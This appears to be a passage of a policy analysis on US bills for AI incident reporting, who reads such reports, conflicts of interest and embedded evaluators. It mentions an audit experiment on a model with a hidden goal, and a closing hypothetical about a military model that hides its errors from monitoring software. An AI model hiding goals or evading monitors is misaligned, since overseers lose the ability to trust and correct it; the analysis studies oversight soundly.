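The July version of Trahan's bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), shows how such a regulator could receive reports, though her revision may have changed some terms. A developer would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident once it had good reason to believe one had occurred. Loss of control of a model would count even if nobody was hurt, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face break-in. Rep. Trahan's office's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation per day, so failing to report an incident for a month could cost a developer $30 million. These terms would fix the first of the five steps, getting the developer to make the report.

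A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would receive the reports and limit access to staff with a specific need to know. Neither Jacobs's announcement nor Hashim and colleagues' comparison covers who could read reports under the other bills.

Under the July bill, only the Commerce Secretary could order a halt, and only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary and give written reasons, but would not need the Under Secretary's agreement. That is an improvement on June 2026, when CAISI's tests had little effect on the decision to restrict Anthropic's models. Still, the power to act on the reports would belong to a member of the same cabinet as the Defense Secretary, not to the specialist who read them.

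The Secretary would also choose the Under Secretary without a Senate vote. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that a single line in the bill's definitions creates the post.

Licensing under the MONITOR Act would keep a model off the market until an official approved it, whereas under an emergency power a model stays on sale until an official acts. An official who wanted to ignore a bad test result would therefore have to sign an approval. But agencies waiting for the model would have a reason to press for quick approval.

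The SAFE draft relies least on what developers choose to tell the government, because evaluators inside the company could see problems for themselves. They would also fix the second step, judging a report, if the government could hire enough of them. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, published a critique of OpenAI's June blueprint which warns that mandatory federal testing is only as strong as CAISI's capacity. Under SAFE, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most other measures would not begin for 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, they would begin in July 2028.

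### Outside Commerce, or outside the executive

Moving reports to Commerce separates the recipient from the military buyer but not from the government's general interest in buying and promoting AI. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) describes a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry. A separate department could operate without Commerce's duty to promote business, but the president would still choose its head.

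The traditional solution is an independent commission whose members the president cannot easily dismiss, but that protection has weakened. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that recent Supreme Court decisions, including one on the president's power to dismiss these members, will significantly erode neutral oversight by independent agencies.

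The Foundation for American Innovation therefore wants Congress to set up an evaluator outside the executive branch, in GAO (Congress's audit office) or a similarly protected new body. The evaluator would test both government models and the commercial ones that most offices use, report to Congress and publish what it could.

The office that receives reports would need deep access to the models. In one experiment that the foundation describes, researchers hid a goal in a model and asked auditors to find it. Auditors with the model's weights and training data succeeded, but a team that could only ask the model questions failed.

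A GAO evaluator would fix the fourth and fifth steps, because it would have no need to protect a supplier and would report to people outside the administration. It could not fix the third, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that Congress may not give executive power to the head of GAO. The office could report that a model is dangerous but could not order anyone to stop using it.

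### Copies and public summaries

A smaller reform would keep the existing recipient but also send the reports to officials it does not control. The July FRONTIER Act would let state attorneys general receive incident reports and sue developers that break the reporting rules. After the Hugging Face break-in, state attorneys general of both parties were more willing than the federal government to confront OpenAI.

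However, the bill would pause a state's case if the US Attorney General sued over the same violations. A Justice Department that wanted to protect a supplier could file its own case and pursue it slowly. This is plausible, since the department has already tried to end the NAACP's pollution suit against xAI because the military needed Grok.

Congress would receive much less than the states, only a yearly report of anonymised, aggregated information, starting by January 1, 2028. A more useful rule would give the relevant committees every serious report, including classified ones, when the agency receives it. Committees can demand documents, question officials and restrict funding, but they have their own ties to industry, including political contributions from contractors.

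Inspectors general, who investigate waste and misconduct inside federal agencies, could also receive copies of safety reports. They already have staff with security clearances and could check whether an office had ignored a report. But they cannot order the office to suspend a model, and the president can remove them.

Public summaries would fix the fifth step more directly. The July bill would require developers to publish redacted audits and justify the redactions, but it would not make the government publish how it responded to a particular incident. A short notice could give the date, the type of incident and the office's decision without explaining how to repeat the failure. Britain's AISI published much more than that within a week of discovering that agents had misbehaved in its tests.

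### Shares, past employers and contract clauses

Under the July bill's strict rules for private auditors, a developer and its auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. Verification organisations must show they are independent of the AI industry. The bill's provisions on reporting and verification set no matching rules for the officials who would read the reports. In their comparison of the three bills, Hashim and colleagues mention no rules on officials' shares, recusal or past employers, and none on contracts between the government and the developers it would regulate.

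The simplest addition would ban those officials from owning shares in developers, instead of only requiring recusal. A ban would have made Emil Michael sell his xAI stake on taking office. For officials who must recuse themselves from matters involving a recent employer, the rule could name a substitute in advance, preferably someone who does not report to the recused official. Officials who make large awards to a contractor are now banned from taking pay from it for one year. Congress could also extend that ban to people who test models or read incident reports.

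These rules would fix the fourth step only for personal conflicts of interest. An official who owns no shares and has never worked in the industry may still work for a department that needs the model.

Contracts could address that institutional conflict by settling in advance what happens after an incident. A clause could require an agency to suspend the affected use after a serious incident unless a named official signed a waiver. It could also require the agency to keep a second model ready. In the earlier illustration, a customer that would lose $300 million of operations acted only when the probability of harm exceeded 1.75%. If a tested substitute cut that loss to $40 million, the threshold would fall to 0.45% ($90 million divided by $20 billion), slightly below the disinterested office's 0.5%.

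A suspension clause would be harder to enforce than to write. Tillipman notes that contract disputes can take months or years to resolve. The clause would mainly protect third parties, who could not enforce it, and the agency would have a strong incentive to waive it. The developer could enforce it by cutting off access to the model, but the June 2026 national security memorandum opposes giving any company that power over a military system. Congress would probably have to require the clause by law and insist on seeing every waiver.

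### Evaluators who need no government permission

Some outside evaluators already work inside AI companies. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that six staff from the research group METR had access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four groups publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

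These evaluators can judge technical evidence and tell the public about it even if a federal office wants it kept secret. They help with the second and fifth steps, and with the first if they find something the developer has missed or withheld. They have no power to stop a model, and the companies accepted them voluntarily. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, called monitors inside the companies one of the most promising suggestions but argued that only legislation could make every company accept them.

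An evaluator's independence also depends on who chooses it. Hashim and colleagues report that the Super Intelligence Force has told developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31. An auditor has a reason not to offend a developer that hired it and could replace it.

The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a clearinghouse that would break that link. A new federal body would accredit auditing firms against minimum standards and assign them to audits, so developers would not pick their own. Companies that opted in would pay fees to support the system. Without a legal duty to join, a developer could stay out. As a federal body, the clearinghouse would still be open to some political pressure, but assigning auditors is a narrower power than deciding what they may publish.

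Supporters of private verification doubt that the government could do the work itself. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece on an earlier draft of the Obernolte-Trahan bill, argues for licensed private verifiers because the necessary tests do not exist yet. In its critique, the Institute for Security and Technology replies, in effect, that with only about five leading developers, government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than building a private market. The government would still have some control over private verifiers, since under the July bill the Under Secretary could revoke a verifier's licence, including when models it had checked turned out to be unsafe.

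In a September letter, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other organisations asked the Senate for mandatory independent audits and binding standards set by the government rather than companies. In October, the group proposed a separate framework that would require developers to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). This would help with the first step, because agents doing internal research can cause problems long before a product goes on sale, and outsiders can easily miss them. The fourth step would be as weak as before if the disclosures went only to offices that depended on the developer.

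### What separation could cost

More readers mean more chances of a leak, and a report on how someone bypassed a model's safeguards could help an attacker do the same. Suppose each office that holds a report has an independent 1% chance of leaking it in a year. If all 50 state attorneys general receive the report as well as the original office, the chance of at least one leak rises from 1% to about 40%. The real figures could be much lower, but the risk still grows with the number of full copies. A sensible compromise would send the technical details to a few cleared specialists and tell everyone else only that a serious report exists and that an office must respond by a certain date.

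A strict separation could also deprive the government of the expertise of the NSA and of former developer staff. The government can avoid this by letting them advise but not decide, and by being stricter about shares than about past jobs, since people who sell their shares keep their knowledge. This works less well if the decision-maker cannot tell good advice from bad. A civilian regulator with only a few specialists might accept whatever the NSA told it.

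Separating the offices could also slow the response to an emergency. In June, the government took only about a day to restrict Anthropic's models. The July bill would allow provisional orders, and sending a copy to a committee need not delay an emergency decision. Some delay might have helped in June, because the bypass proved narrow. But if a model were helping someone attack a hospital, a day of arguing over who had authority could do real damage.

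The executive branch has good reasons to examine models carefully, especially for a secret bias towards their developer. But those reasons concern only risks to the government, and they did not keep Grok off classified systems after the NSA's warning. The Foundation for American Innovation adds that officials with enough access to check a model could also shape it in their own favour. It thinks developers might welcome an outside evaluator, because a company under pressure to plant a hidden bias could truthfully answer that the evaluator would probably find it.

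### A fault in a model on a classified network

Suppose a developer discovers that a model on a classified military network sometimes hides its errors from the military's monitoring software. Nobody has been hurt, and analysts rely on the model every day. The developer tells the Pentagon. The table shows what each arrangement would add.

| Arrangement | Who would know | Who could act |
|---|---|---|
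| Rules in December 2026 | The developer, the Pentagon and perhaps a contractor that runs the system | The Pentagon |
| July FRONTIER Act | Also Commerce, if the fault counts as an incident | Also Commerce, but only over a qualifying catastrophic risk |
| Copies to an inspector general and congressional committees | Also both of those | The inspector could investigate; committees could question officials and restrict money |
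| Embedded evaluators | Also the evaluators, if they have clearance or the commercial version shares the fault | Nobody new |
| Suspension clause | Nobody new | The Pentagon, which would have to pause the affected use or sign a waiver |

The July bill would help less than it appears to. Its category for deceptive models covers only those that deceive their developer, but this one deceived a customer. The fault might still count as loss of control, which the bill does not define. State attorneys general could receive a report, but the developer could not lawfully send classified details to anyone without clearance.

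Commerce would also have trouble halting the model. The bill excludes risks from "lawful activity of the Federal Government" from its definition of catastrophic risk, so Commerce could not issue an emergency order over a danger that arose only from lawful military use. If the commercial version had the same fault and posed a catastrophic risk to the public, Commerce could restrict that version. An order to the developer would not necessarily switch off a copy already running on a military network. In the Anthropic litigation, the government did not dispute evidence that the company could not shut down a deployed model.

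The SAFE draft's evaluators might find the fault sooner, because they would test models before release, but they could miss a fault that appeared only with classified data. Sending copies of the report to Congress would do the most to prevent the Pentagon from quietly ignoring it. A committee could ask the next day why analysts were still using the model, but making them stop would require a new law or the next budget. Until then, only the Pentagon could turn the model off.
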